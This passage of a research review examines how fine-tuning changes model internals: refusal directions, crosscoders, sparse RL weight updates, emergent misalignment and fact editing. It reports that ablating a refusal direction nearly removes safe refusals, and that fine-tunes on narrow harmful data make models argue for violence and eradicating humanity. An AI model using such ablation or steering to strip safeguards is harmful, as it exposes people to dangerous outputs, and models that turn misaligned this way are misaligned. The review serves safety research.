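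Their case study of refusal is stronger because it includes an intervention. Earlier research had found a direction in chat models that controls whether they refuse harmful requests. In Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues tried to rebuild this direction from the 64 base-model features whose activity in the chat model rose most on harmful requests. The rebuilt direction had a cosine of 0.51 with the original, so it captured only 26 per cent of the original's squared length. Yet ablating the rebuilt direction cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 per cent to about 10 per cent, as ablating the original did. Adding the rebuilt direction made the model refuse harmless requests about half the time.

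When they instead chose 64 features by their activity in the base model, the rebuilt direction hardly induced refusals, and ablating it left about 70 per cent of responses safe. Only five features appeared in both lists. Chat training seems to have brought into use features that previously had little to do with harmful requests. The comparison exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the second direction was further from the original one, with a cosine of 0.34. Since three quarters of the refusal direction lies outside the 64 features, part of that direction could still be new.

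These results also show that the number of directions depends on the method used to find them. Refusal takes one direction when it is computed from average activations, but controlling refusal well with autoencoder features took at least 32 of them.

### Why crosscoders overlook small changes

A crosscoder, which learns one list of features for both models, seems better suited to finding what fine-tuning added. *Delta-Crosscoder* explains why the standard version often fails on narrow fine-tunes. The crosscoder is trained to reconstruct both models' activations, but only a fixed number of features can be active at once. Suppose fine-tuning adds a shift with a squared length of 4 to the activations at one token in a hundred. Representing that shift reduces the squared reconstruction error by an average of 0.04 per token. Training will favour a feature that both models use and that reduces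 the error by 1 per token, even if the small shift causes all of the new behaviour.

The proposed method adds a second training objective. If Δ is the difference between the two models' activations, z the list of feature values, and D_base and D_ft the matrices that rebuild each model's activations, the new term is

‖Δ − (D_ft − D_base)z‖².

Only features reserved for differences can lower this term, so shared features can't displace them. To make the differences larger, the training data includes answers written by each model, which both models process.

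The paper tests this on ten narrow fine-tunes of the same kinds that Minder and colleagues studied. In all ten, the method found features that changed behaviour when used for steering. An earlier design with reserved features succeeded on six and the standard design on four, although the paper lists five for one of its two settings. When both models were identical, the method found no features that distinguished them.

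A single feature was enough to induce each false fact. Adding the feature for one of them to the original model made it agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The models trained on harmful advice had two relevant features, one for harmful answers and one for refusals. Steering against the harmful feature reduced harmful answers, but less reliably than steering towards it produced them in the original model. The feature was therefore closer to sufficient than to necessary, and subtracting it only partly corrected the behaviour. The crosscoders also used the fine-tuning data by default. An outside auditor would often lack this data, but the paper reports similar results without it.

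### Few weights or few directions

A weight change can also be sparse, meaning that most weights stay the same. A sparse change doesn't necessarily have low rank. For example, changing every diagonal entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and nothing else alters only one weight in 4,096, but the change has the highest possible rank. A change can also have low rank without being sparse, as with [1 1; 1 1], which alters every weight in a 2 × 2 matrix but has rank 1.

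Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found sparse changes of this kind. In reinforcement learning, training raises the probability of answers that earn a high reward. They compared published models before and after this stage, counting a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of weights were unchanged, against 6 to 15 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce example answers. (Their definition of reinforcement learning includes methods that learn from pairs of better and worse answers.)

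Although few weights changed, they were spread over nearly every matrix in every layer. In the four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues report rank, the changes had on average more than 99 per cent of the highest possible rank. They then retrained two models from the start, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The retrained models matched or beat the fully trained ones on every test, and at least 90 per cent of their weights ended up the same.

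The share of weights that fine-tuning changes seems to depend more on the type of data than on the reward. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model wrote itself left 91 per cent of weights unchanged in one model, while a preference method applied to unfamiliar answers left only about 7 per cent unchanged in another. Some of these are public models with different training settings, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the data.

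Some of the sparsity comes from rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that these models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. For a weight of 0.05, the threshold is about 0.0002. A typical learning rate is 0.000003, so a weight moving by that much at each step would need about 65 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed.

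Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, measured sparsity again with a threshold that scales with each weight. They still found far more weights unchanged after reinforcement learning (36 to 92 per cent) than after supervised fine-tuning (0.6 to 18.8 per cent), but most of the sparsity vanished when they raised the learning rate. They don't think rounding explains everything, because training runs with different data tended to change the same weights. In one layer, across five models with the same starting point, the overlap between the changed weights was about 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance.

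Rounding may also help explain the high rank. If rounding removes the smallest entry of the rank-1 change [1 2; 2 4], the result, [0 2; 2 4], is sparser but has rank 2. The square of its largest singular value is still 97 per cent of the sum of the squared singular values. A change can therefore have nearly full rank and still lie mostly along one direction, because rank counts every nonzero singular value equally, however small.

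Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) report such a pattern in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. Adding only the largest term of each matrix's change to the original model recovered on average 99 per cent of the reasoning performance of the model trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning needed more terms, and its weight changes were 10 to 100 times as large. The AuditBench models are not a clear exception, even though much of their training was supervised, because LoRA limits the rank from the start. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) finds that in reinforcement learning, too, the largest term accounts for a greater share of the change with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

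The 99 per cent figure depends on a rescaling step, which *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) also uses. Before testing the largest term, researchers scale it up to the size of the whole weight change. If it held only 4 per cent of the squared total, they would multiply it by five. The test therefore shows that an amplified version of one term is sufficient for the reasoning gain. The term's original share of the weight change has to be reported separately.

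Removing the largest term might not remove the gain in reasoning. When Cai and colleagues tested other terms one at a time, several with fairly large singular values also improved reasoning substantially, though less than the first. If an unwanted behaviour had the same structure, the other terms could sustain it after a developer subtracted the first.

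## Emergent misalignment: one shared direction or several

If the same direction caused emergent misalignment in every affected model, developers could find it once and ablate it wherever the problem appeared. They would have to find a new direction for each model if the direction depended on the training set.

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the fine-tuned model answered questions unrelated to programming by suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and arguing for eradicating humanity. Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes.

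Most studies, including that of Minder and colleagues, report how often a coherent answer scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment. This rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions but only 6 per cent on a wider set of 48. Rates from different studies are therefore not comparable.

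### How researchers extract the direction

Soligo and colleagues argued for a shared direction in 2025. They computed a direction v like a typical steering vector, but from a fine-tuned model's own answers. It is the average activation for answers that a judge rated misaligned, minus the average for answers it rated aligned.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) claim in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that models fine-tuned on different harmful data yield nearly the same direction v, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Adding v makes a model more misaligned, and removing it makes the model less so.

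This direction is the difference between two kinds of answer within one model, whereas the shift caused by fine-tuning is the difference between two models on the same text. Suppose the original model already represents reckless text along a direction r, and several fine-tunes make reckless answers more common by quite different means. The method would find something close to r in every fine-tuned model, even though the shifts that made reckless answers more common had little in common. A high cosine similarity between the directions extracted from two models is therefore better evidence that both represent bad answers similarly than that fine-tuning changed both in the same way.

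### Agreement among advice-style fine-tunes

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on two 32-billion-parameter models, Olmo-3.1 and Qwen2.5. The original claim rests mostly on advice data, and they included other kinds of data as well. They also rewrote some datasets as programming tasks without changing their content. In the rewritten aesthetic dataset, for example, the user asks for a function called preferred_music_style, and the code returns a sentence about a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

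| Model | Training sets compared | Mean cosine over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

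The first and fourth rows support a shared direction. The fourth is more striking because the subject of the training can't easily explain the result. A model trained on harmless tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorders, yields almost the same direction as one trained on dangerous medical advice.

Nadaf measured how far activation shifts point the same way in three public LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which were trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. The three scored 0.90 on an index of this similarity, against 0.11 for matched random LoRA updates. This tests for a shared direction more directly than comparing answers within each model. But random updates are a weak baseline, since harmless fine-tunes on advice might also move activations in a common direction.

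In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether the agreement extends to components. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each of the same three kinds of advice and extracted a misalignment direction from each copy at layer 23. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original while both processed the same question. A head scored highly if copying its output turned the activation at layer 23 towards the misalignment direction.

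Haseeb and Tahir tested 368 heads, and three of them ranked in the top five in all three models. If the rankings were unrelated, the chance of even one head doing so would be about one in a thousand. However, any fine-tuning on advice might change these three heads a great deal. Haseeb and Tahir also trained a model on good medical advice, and ranking its heads in the same way would help to test this.

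They tested the top five heads in each model by replacing their outputs with the original model's while the fine-tuned model wrote its answers. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, no change | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
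| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed at least as coherent as before. These are large effects for so few heads, though the test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each. The heads account for only part of the change. Copying all five into the original model moved the activation at layer 23 towards the misalignment direction about half as far as fine-tuning did in the financial and sports models, and about a fifth as far in the medical model, where restoring the heads helped least.

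Haseeb and Tahir also exchanged the outputs of the three shared heads between models. They scored how much more likely a misaligned answer was than an aligned one under each model. The financial model scored 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original model's heads and −0.037 with the medical model's heads, so the medical heads recovered a little over half of the difference. Across the six possible exchanges, the average recovery ranged from 59 to 119 per cent, so the heads are at least partly interchangeable.

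Haseeb and Tahir scored all three models on answers that the medical model had written, and derived all three directions from the same 50 pairs of these answers. Differences in subject or style between the good and bad answers would therefore affect every direction in the same way, and could make the models look more alike than they are. They acknowledge that the direction may partly reflect content or style.

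### Where the agreement breaks down

The insecure-code rows of Li and colleagues' comparison are the main evidence against a single direction. Li and colleagues also tested what the low cosines mean for correction, using the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. This model gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Ablating its own direction reduced the rate to 1.30 per cent, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code version of Olmo raised it to 15.28 per cent.

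A developer who tried to repair the medical model by ablating the insecure-code direction would have more than tripled its misalignment. The reason is unclear. The increase doesn't mean that the two directions are opposites, because ablation removes the component along a direction whether it is positive or negative. The directions are also so close to perpendicular that ablating one removes at most about 1 per cent of the squared length of the other. The insecure-code direction may carry something that was restraining the medical model. Alternatively, ablating any of many other directions at that layer might have a similar effect, which could have been tested by ablating a random direction. The result comes from one model and one layer, and Li and colleagues didn't report the reverse test of ablating the medical direction in the insecure-code model.

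The low cosines could have several causes. Noise might contribute, because the models trained on code-format data gave fewer misaligned answers, which makes the averages less reliable. Code format reduced the rate of misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. But noise alone could lower a true cosine of 0.8 to 0.05 only if the squared length of the noise in one of the directions were about 255 times that of the signal. Noise could more plausibly account for the cosine of 0.46 between the two versions of the medical data.

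The direction from a code-trained model may also have a large programming component. Suppose misaligned answers from an advice model differ from its aligned ones by 4a + b, where a stands for harmful intent and b for a confident tone. In a code model, the difference is a + 4c, where c stands for programming. If a, b and c are perpendicular unit vectors, the cosine between the two differences is 4/17, or about 0.24, although both include harmful intent.

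This would fit what insecure-code models write. Cao and colleagues scored harmful answers from 0 to 100 for programming content that the request didn't call for, and those from Qwen3.5-27B trained on insecure code averaged 40 on one benchmark. If misaligned answers contain more code than aligned ones, the subtraction will include that difference. A low cosine would then show that the extracted directions don't transfer, but the models could still share a harmful direction.

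### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, strongest on prompts that the original model represents as similar to the training data. They tested this with 12 fine-tuned models, made from six original models and four harmful datasets.

For each fine-tune, they ran the original model on the training prompts and averaged the activations at the last token in a middle layer. They recorded the same activation for each of 822 test prompts from a public collection of user questions, and measured its distance from the training average as 1 minus the cosine similarity. The fine-tuned model then answered the test prompts, and GPT-5.4 scored the answers for evilness from 0 to 100. They sorted the prompts by distance into groups of up to 20 and compared each group's average evilness with its distance.

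The Spearman correlation between a group's distance and its evilness score averaged −0.73. This measure uses only the order of the values, and would be −1 if every more distant group had a lower score. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the prompts alone don't explain the pattern.

Averaging prompts in groups of 20 makes the correlation between distance and evilness look stronger than it is for single prompts. If distance explained only 6 per cent of the variation in evilness between prompts (a correlation of −0.24), and the rest varied independently, the group averages would have a correlation of about −0.74. Li and colleagues also show the layer with the strongest correlation in each model, though they found the pattern at many layers. Their results support a broad tendency, but not reliable predictions for individual questions.

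Distance may partly reflect how open-ended a prompt is. With the three advice datasets, closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which gave the model more room to say something harmful. Insecure code did not show this pattern, so open-endedness is an incomplete explanation. The correlation also depends on how distance is measured. When Li and colleagues used straight-line distance instead of cosine distance, the correlation for Gemma trained on insecure code became positive, because straight-line distance mostly followed the length of the activations.

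Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could change the evilness score by 50 points or more, but distance hardly predicted these changes. Projection onto the extracted misalignment direction predicted them well in one of three models, with a correlation of 0.69, and poorly or moderately in the other two. Li and colleagues did better with a new direction for each model, fitted to predict evilness from the original model's activations. Correlations were 0.53 to 0.75 for added tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrased questions. The new directions had an advantage because they were fitted to evilness scores, while the extracted direction came from a subtraction. Still, the results show that a single direction can be informative within one fine-tune even if not all fine-tunes share it.

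### Prompted and fine-tuned misalignment

A popular explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model takes on an evil persona. If so, it might behave like a model told to be evil. Li and colleagues compared four models trained on insecure code with their original versions, which were given either a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling them to be evil or eight example questions with evil answers.

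The test used 2,000 unfiltered prompts, because the earlier 822 had been chosen by checking which ones a model with an evil system prompt would answer harmfully. The table gives the correlation between distance and evilness.

| Model | Insecure-code fine-tune | Evil system prompt | Eight evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
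| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | 0.43 |

Fine-tuning produced the pattern in every model, but neither kind of prompt did so consistently. Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that prompting shows no trend, which their own figures contradict. The evil system prompt produced the same pattern as fine-tuning in Olmo and a strong opposite pattern in Gemma. Its average correlation is near zero largely because these two strong correlations cancel out.

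The comparison counts against the idea that fine-tuning switches on a persona to the same degree on every question. A prompted model and a fine-tuned model can both give evil answers, but on different questions. Testing a correction on questions that bring out misbehaviour in the prompted model may therefore miss the ones on which the fine-tuned model is worst.

However, the test slightly favours fine-tuning, because it always measures distance from the insecure-code data. There is no particular reason to expect a system prompt to work best near that data. For the eight examples, distance from the examples themselves would have been a fairer measure.

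The pattern across questions also doesn't show how many directions the shift occupies. Suppose fine-tuning changes one matrix by uwᵀ, which shifts an activation h by (w·h)u. If w·h is 10 for the training prompts, 8 for similar ones and 1 for distant ones, misbehaviour will fall with distance from the training prompts, even though every shift lies along u. A system prompt that added 5u on every question would show no such pattern, yet it would shift activations along the same direction. A prompt and a fine-tune could also affect the same questions through entirely different directions. Li and colleagues' correlations concern which inputs a change affects, so identifying the directions requires comparing the activations directly.

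Nadaf comes closer to doing so. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations came from the description. For each of four subjects, including code, Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference. The directions from different subjects overlapped far more than random directions would.

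Adding the prompt-derived directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time, while a random vector of the same length produced none. Removing them from a model fine-tuned on bad advice eliminated 36 per cent of its misalignment (95 per cent interval: 17 to 52), while removing random directions had almost no effect. So prompted and fine-tuned misalignment overlap in this model, but the overlap seems to explain only part of the fine-tuned behaviour. The rest may lie along other directions, or later layers may restore what the intervention removes.

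Removing the same directions throughout fine-tuning had a much larger effect, reducing misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. It also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, rather than only preventing the misalignment from spreading to other subjects. Nadaf compared these directions with an equal number of random ones but did not match them for how much of the activations they carry, and all the results come from one model.

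### Adding the fine-tuning shift to the original model

Cao and colleagues studied six models trained on insecure code. They averaged, over 6,000 coding requests, the shift that fine-tuning caused in each model. They then multiplied this shift by three and added it to the original model at two to four middle layers while the model read a harmful request and wrote its first few tokens.

When steered, all six models complied with more harmful requests than their fine-tuned versions did. On a benchmark of 313 requests, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave coherent harmful answers to 57.5 per cent when steered and 21.7 per cent when fine-tuned. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 20.4 and 0.6 per cent. In Llama, the vector largely created this behaviour rather than reproducing it, since the fine-tuned model barely had it.

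The multiplier is part of the reason. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, Cao and colleagues added the shift at its natural size in each of the first 16 layers, and one of the 313 answers was harmful. When they added it at two and a half times that size, 37 per cent were harmful. An amplified mean shift can therefore be enough to cause harmful behaviour when the natural one is not. The benchmarks also measure compliance with harmful requests, which Domingues and colleagues distinguish from emergent misalignment. A vector that only weakened refusals would score well on them.

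In a control, steering with the mean shift from a secure-code fine-tune produced no harmful answers, so the effect isn't common to all fine-tuning on code. The result is harder to interpret because the secure-code model itself gave harmful answers to 9.9 per cent of the requests, about half the insecure-code model's rate. Its mean shift evidently didn't capture whatever caused those answers.

Cao and colleagues also built vectors from the main directions along which the shift varied between prompts. They subtracted the mean shift from each prompt's shift, took the top k directions of variation, and added them together, giving more weight to directions with more variation. They then scaled the sum to the length of the mean shift.

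| Directions combined | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0% | 3.8% | 7.0% | 8.6% | 9.9% | 13.4% | 13.1% | 33.6% |

They conclude that the harmful effect is concentrated in a low-dimensional subspace, because the rate stops rising at ten directions. The experiment can't establish this, because each test adds a single vector, however many directions went into it, and that vector never has more than 40 per cent of the mean shift's effect. Subtracting the mean first also removes the most effective part of the shift. Testing the mean shift's projection onto the top ten directions separately from the remainder would show where its effect lies. The figures are also unstable, since the mean shift produced a different rate, 23.3 per cent, in the main experiment with nominally the same settings.

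In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) used a mean shift to explain a narrower failure. They fine-tuned four small models on answers that were appropriate in context, such as advising researchers to keep their data so that others can reproduce the results. The models then advised keeping the personal data of a phone app's users. Across the four models, the share of misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4 per cent to 12–31 per cent, but it stayed at or below 2 per cent on the standard questions for emergent misalignment.

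Bakman and colleagues measured the shift at the last token of each training question and averaged it across questions at every layer. Adding these averages to the original model's activations while it read the privacy questions caused much more misalignment than adding random vectors did. The original model represented the research and privacy questions similarly, and fine-tuning shifted the two in similar directions. In the example with uwᵀ, the shifts would also be similar if both sets of questions had a large value of w·h. Questions from two unrelated datasets had less similar representations and shifts.

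To test whether the similarity matters, they fine-tuned the models again while subtracting a multiple of the average privacy-question activation from the activations on the training questions. This substantially reduced misalignment in most settings. However, the models also learned the training answers less fully, with the loss falling from 3.99 to 1.32 instead of 0.94. Weaker learning may therefore explain part of the improvement.

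Bakman and colleagues extracted separate directions for privacy, gender equality and physical safety, using the same subtraction of aligned from misaligned answers as Soligo and colleagues. The three directions were nearly perpendicular. The method therefore doesn't always find a common direction when a judge disapproves of some answers, which makes the high cosine similarities among advice-style fine-tunes more informative. The result also means that a model can give misaligned answers without using the direction those fine-tunes share.

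### Weighing the two accounts

There is good evidence for a shared direction in conversational data. Findings on extracted directions, shifts and attention heads all support it, and the agreement extends to the aesthetic dataset, which contains no harmful advice. But most of this evidence comes from three datasets that the same researchers made in the same style, so there are fewer independent confirmations than papers.

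There is equally strong evidence that a direction depends on the training data, at least enough to limit how far it transfers. The insecure-code direction made the medical model worse, and changing only the format of the training data lowered the cosine similarity. Domingues and colleagues tested fine-tunes of eight models on 13 datasets for eight kinds of misbehaviour, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in quite different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that details such as the length of the training answers strongly affect both misalignment and realignment, and that there is only limited evidence for stable internal signatures.

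The two accounts are compatible if harmful fine-tunes produce one shared component and others that depend on the training data. This seems most likely, though nobody has isolated a component shared by the advice and code fine-tunes. To test for one, researchers could split the insecure-code direction into a part parallel to the advice direction and a part perpendicular to it, then ablate each in both models. The cosine between the financial-advice and insecure-code directions is 0.18, so the parallel part would hold only 3 per cent of the squared length, but it could still have most of the effect. If ablating it reduced misalignment in both models, a correction borrowed from another model could work once developers had removed the part specific to code. If only the perpendicular part mattered in the code model, developers would need to know what kind of data had caused the misalignment before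 choosing a direction to ablate.

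## Editing facts where they appear to be stored

Ablating a direction leaves a model's weights unchanged, but developers can also look for the component that causes a fault and rewrite its weights. Researchers have tested this approach most thoroughly on facts, because facts have known answers, which makes edits easy to check. Experiments since 2023 suggest that finding the layer that stores a fact may not make the fact easier to edit.

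### Tracing one fact through a model

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching used to look for the activations that carry a fact. The method runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

In the clean run, the model outputs "Seattle", and the researcher saves every activation. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer, so the model can no longer identify the building. In the restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but replaces the activation at one token and one layer with the one saved from the clean run. The later layers then run as usual.

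Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give figures for this prompt. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring one activation raised it to 0.462, the share recovered would be

(0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5.

If restoring an activation recovers half of the lost probability while the rest of the name is still noisy, that activation must carry much of the information the model needs to answer.

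Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the layer 15 activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

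They also repeated the tracing with the feed-forward outputs at that token frozen at their corrupted values. Restoring an activation in the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring one in a higher layer worked almost as well as before. This suggests that the feed-forward blocks in between turn the name into information about the building.

However, tracing locates activations, while an edit changes weights. Because activations accumulate from layer to layer, the large effect at layer 15 doesn't show which layer supplied the fact. Researchers also tend to restore the feed-forward outputs of five or ten neighbouring layers together, which gives a larger effect but a less precise location.

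### Rewriting one layer

Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers look up facts about a subject. To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites the second weight matrix, W, of one feed-forward block. They treat W as a memory. The block's neuron values form a key, k, that identifies the subject, and the output, Wk, is the value the memory returns.

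To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first finds the subject's key. It runs the model on the name after 50 short random texts and averages the neuron values at the name's last token. It then searches for a new output, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing its predictions after "The Space Needle is a" as little as possible. This second condition is meant to stop the model from forgetting what kind of thing the Space Needle is. Finally, ROME replaces W with

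W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*),

where k\* is the subject's key and C is estimated from the keys that Wikipedia text produces. The new matrix returns v\* for k\*, and C directs the change away from keys that are common in ordinary text.

The edit can also change the outputs for other subjects with similar keys. For example, let W be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, ignore C, and suppose the key (1, 1) should return (5, 1). The formula adds [2 2; 0 0] to W, giving [3 2; 0 1]. The key (1, 1) now returns (5, 1), and the perpendicular key (1, −1) still returns (1, −1). But the key (1, 0), which overlaps with the edited key, now returns (3, 0) instead of (1, 0).

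Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements for models to learn. In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, the edited model almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and did so on 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. For prompts about similar subjects, the correct answer was still more probable than the new one in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. The edits worked in only one direction, so changing where the Space Needle is would not change the answer to a question about which landmark is in Seattle.

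Edits worked best at the last token of the name and in the middle layers, which roughly matches the tracing results. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they knew where the model stores facts. But they also conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward blocks could store any fact equally well. If that is right, an edit to one of these blocks should succeed whether or not the original fact was stored there.

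### Tracing strength and editing success

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing also works for individual facts, meaning that if it places one fact in layer 3 and another in layer 17, each is easiest to edit in the layer where it was placed.

Hase and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly. ROME and a related method, MEMIT, usually edit GPT-J somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The researchers used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, making a separate edit at each of nine layers.

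Each edit's score was the rise in the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. For example, a rise from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

They then used regression to see what predicts an edit's score. The layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent. The two together explained 94.8 per cent, so tracing added almost nothing to the prediction.

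These percentages exaggerate how much the choice of layer matters. ROME averaged above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation must come from the difference between the last layer and the others. This left little for tracing to predict, but tracing did poorly on other measures too. When Hase and colleagues scored ROME's edits on paraphrases, the layer explained 27.9 per cent of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 30.3 per cent.

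Replacing a fact might be the wrong task for tracing to predict, so Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks. They also tested MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, and fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight could move. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) reports that MEMIT can edit up to 10,000 facts. The table gives the percentage of variation explained for two of the four editing methods.

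| Goal of the edit | ROME, layer alone | ROME, layer and tracing | Fine-tuning five layers, layer alone | Fine-tuning five layers, layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a false answer | 94.7 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Give the answer from the corrupted run | 29.4 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Make the true answer less likely | 85.7 | 85.8 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
| Make the true answer more likely | 88.0 | 88.0 | 42.4 | 43.6 |
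| Give the true answer despite noise in the name | 42.2 | 42.5 | 63.4 | 66.6 |

Tracing helped most in the last task, which recreates the conditions of tracing. It added 3.2 points there when five layers were fine-tuned, the largest gain for any combination of task and method. Even so, using the same early or middle layer for every fact worked better than following the tracing results. In the task closest to removing unwanted behaviour, making a true answer less likely, tracing added at most 0.3 points with any method.

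Facts may be spread over so many layers that any edit would change part of one, so Hase and colleagues separately examined 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For ROME, tracing raised the explained variation in editing success only from 92.7 to 92.9 per cent. They found much the same with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, and a method that locates facts by setting activations to zero. All of these tests used short factual prompts and models with no more than six billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

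Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some of them happen to do so. The residual stream makes this plausible. Suppose five layers each add one unit along a direction that favours "Seattle", and an edit makes a different layer add ten units along a direction that favours "Paris". The model will answer "Paris", although the five units for "Seattle" are still there. Tracing would correctly identify the layers that hold the original fact, but the edit would work without changing them.

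This explanation requires later layers to use information from an unusual place. Both papers cite Zhao and colleagues (2021) on changing the order of layers. Meng and colleagues take that work to show that reordering has little effect, whereas Hase and colleagues take it to show that arbitrary swaps do great damage, and they leave the question open.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where activations carry a fact, which is a different question from where to edit the weights. They don't conclude that tracing is useless. It drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average.

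### The best edit at a random location

An edit at some location may fail because the location is wrong or because the edit is poor. To distinguish these causes, Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, looked for the best possible edit at each location. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, using 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions.

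Wang and Veitch started from an earlier method called inference-time intervention. It trains a simple classifier, or probe, on each attention head's output to tell true answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It steers each selected head by adding to its output the difference between its average outputs for true and false answers. Wang and Veitch repeated the steering with 16 sets of 16 random heads. The selected heads did much better, and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect.

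This is weaker evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness than it appears, because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the steering vectors. If a head's outputs barely differ between true and false answers, its vector will be mostly noise, so steering that head may fail only because the vector is bad.

Wang and Veitch therefore trained the vectors instead. If o contains the outputs of all the heads in one layer and W is the matrix that writes them into the residual stream, their edit adds

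(a·o)Wb,

where a and b are learned. The vector b has a separate part for each head, and they set it to zero for all but the chosen heads. The product a·o determines how strongly the edit acts on each token. They trained a and b on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the true answer relative to the false one, up to a limit. For comparison, they trained a rank-1 LoRA update on the output matrix of every attention block, and treated this as the best result that aligning the whole model could achieve.

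Wang and Veitch scored answers by multiplying truthfulness by informativeness, because a model that declines every question would otherwise look perfectly truthful. Trained edits to the 16 selected heads did about as well as updating the whole model, but so did trained edits to many of the random sets of heads. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these single-head edits matched the whole-model update, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe.

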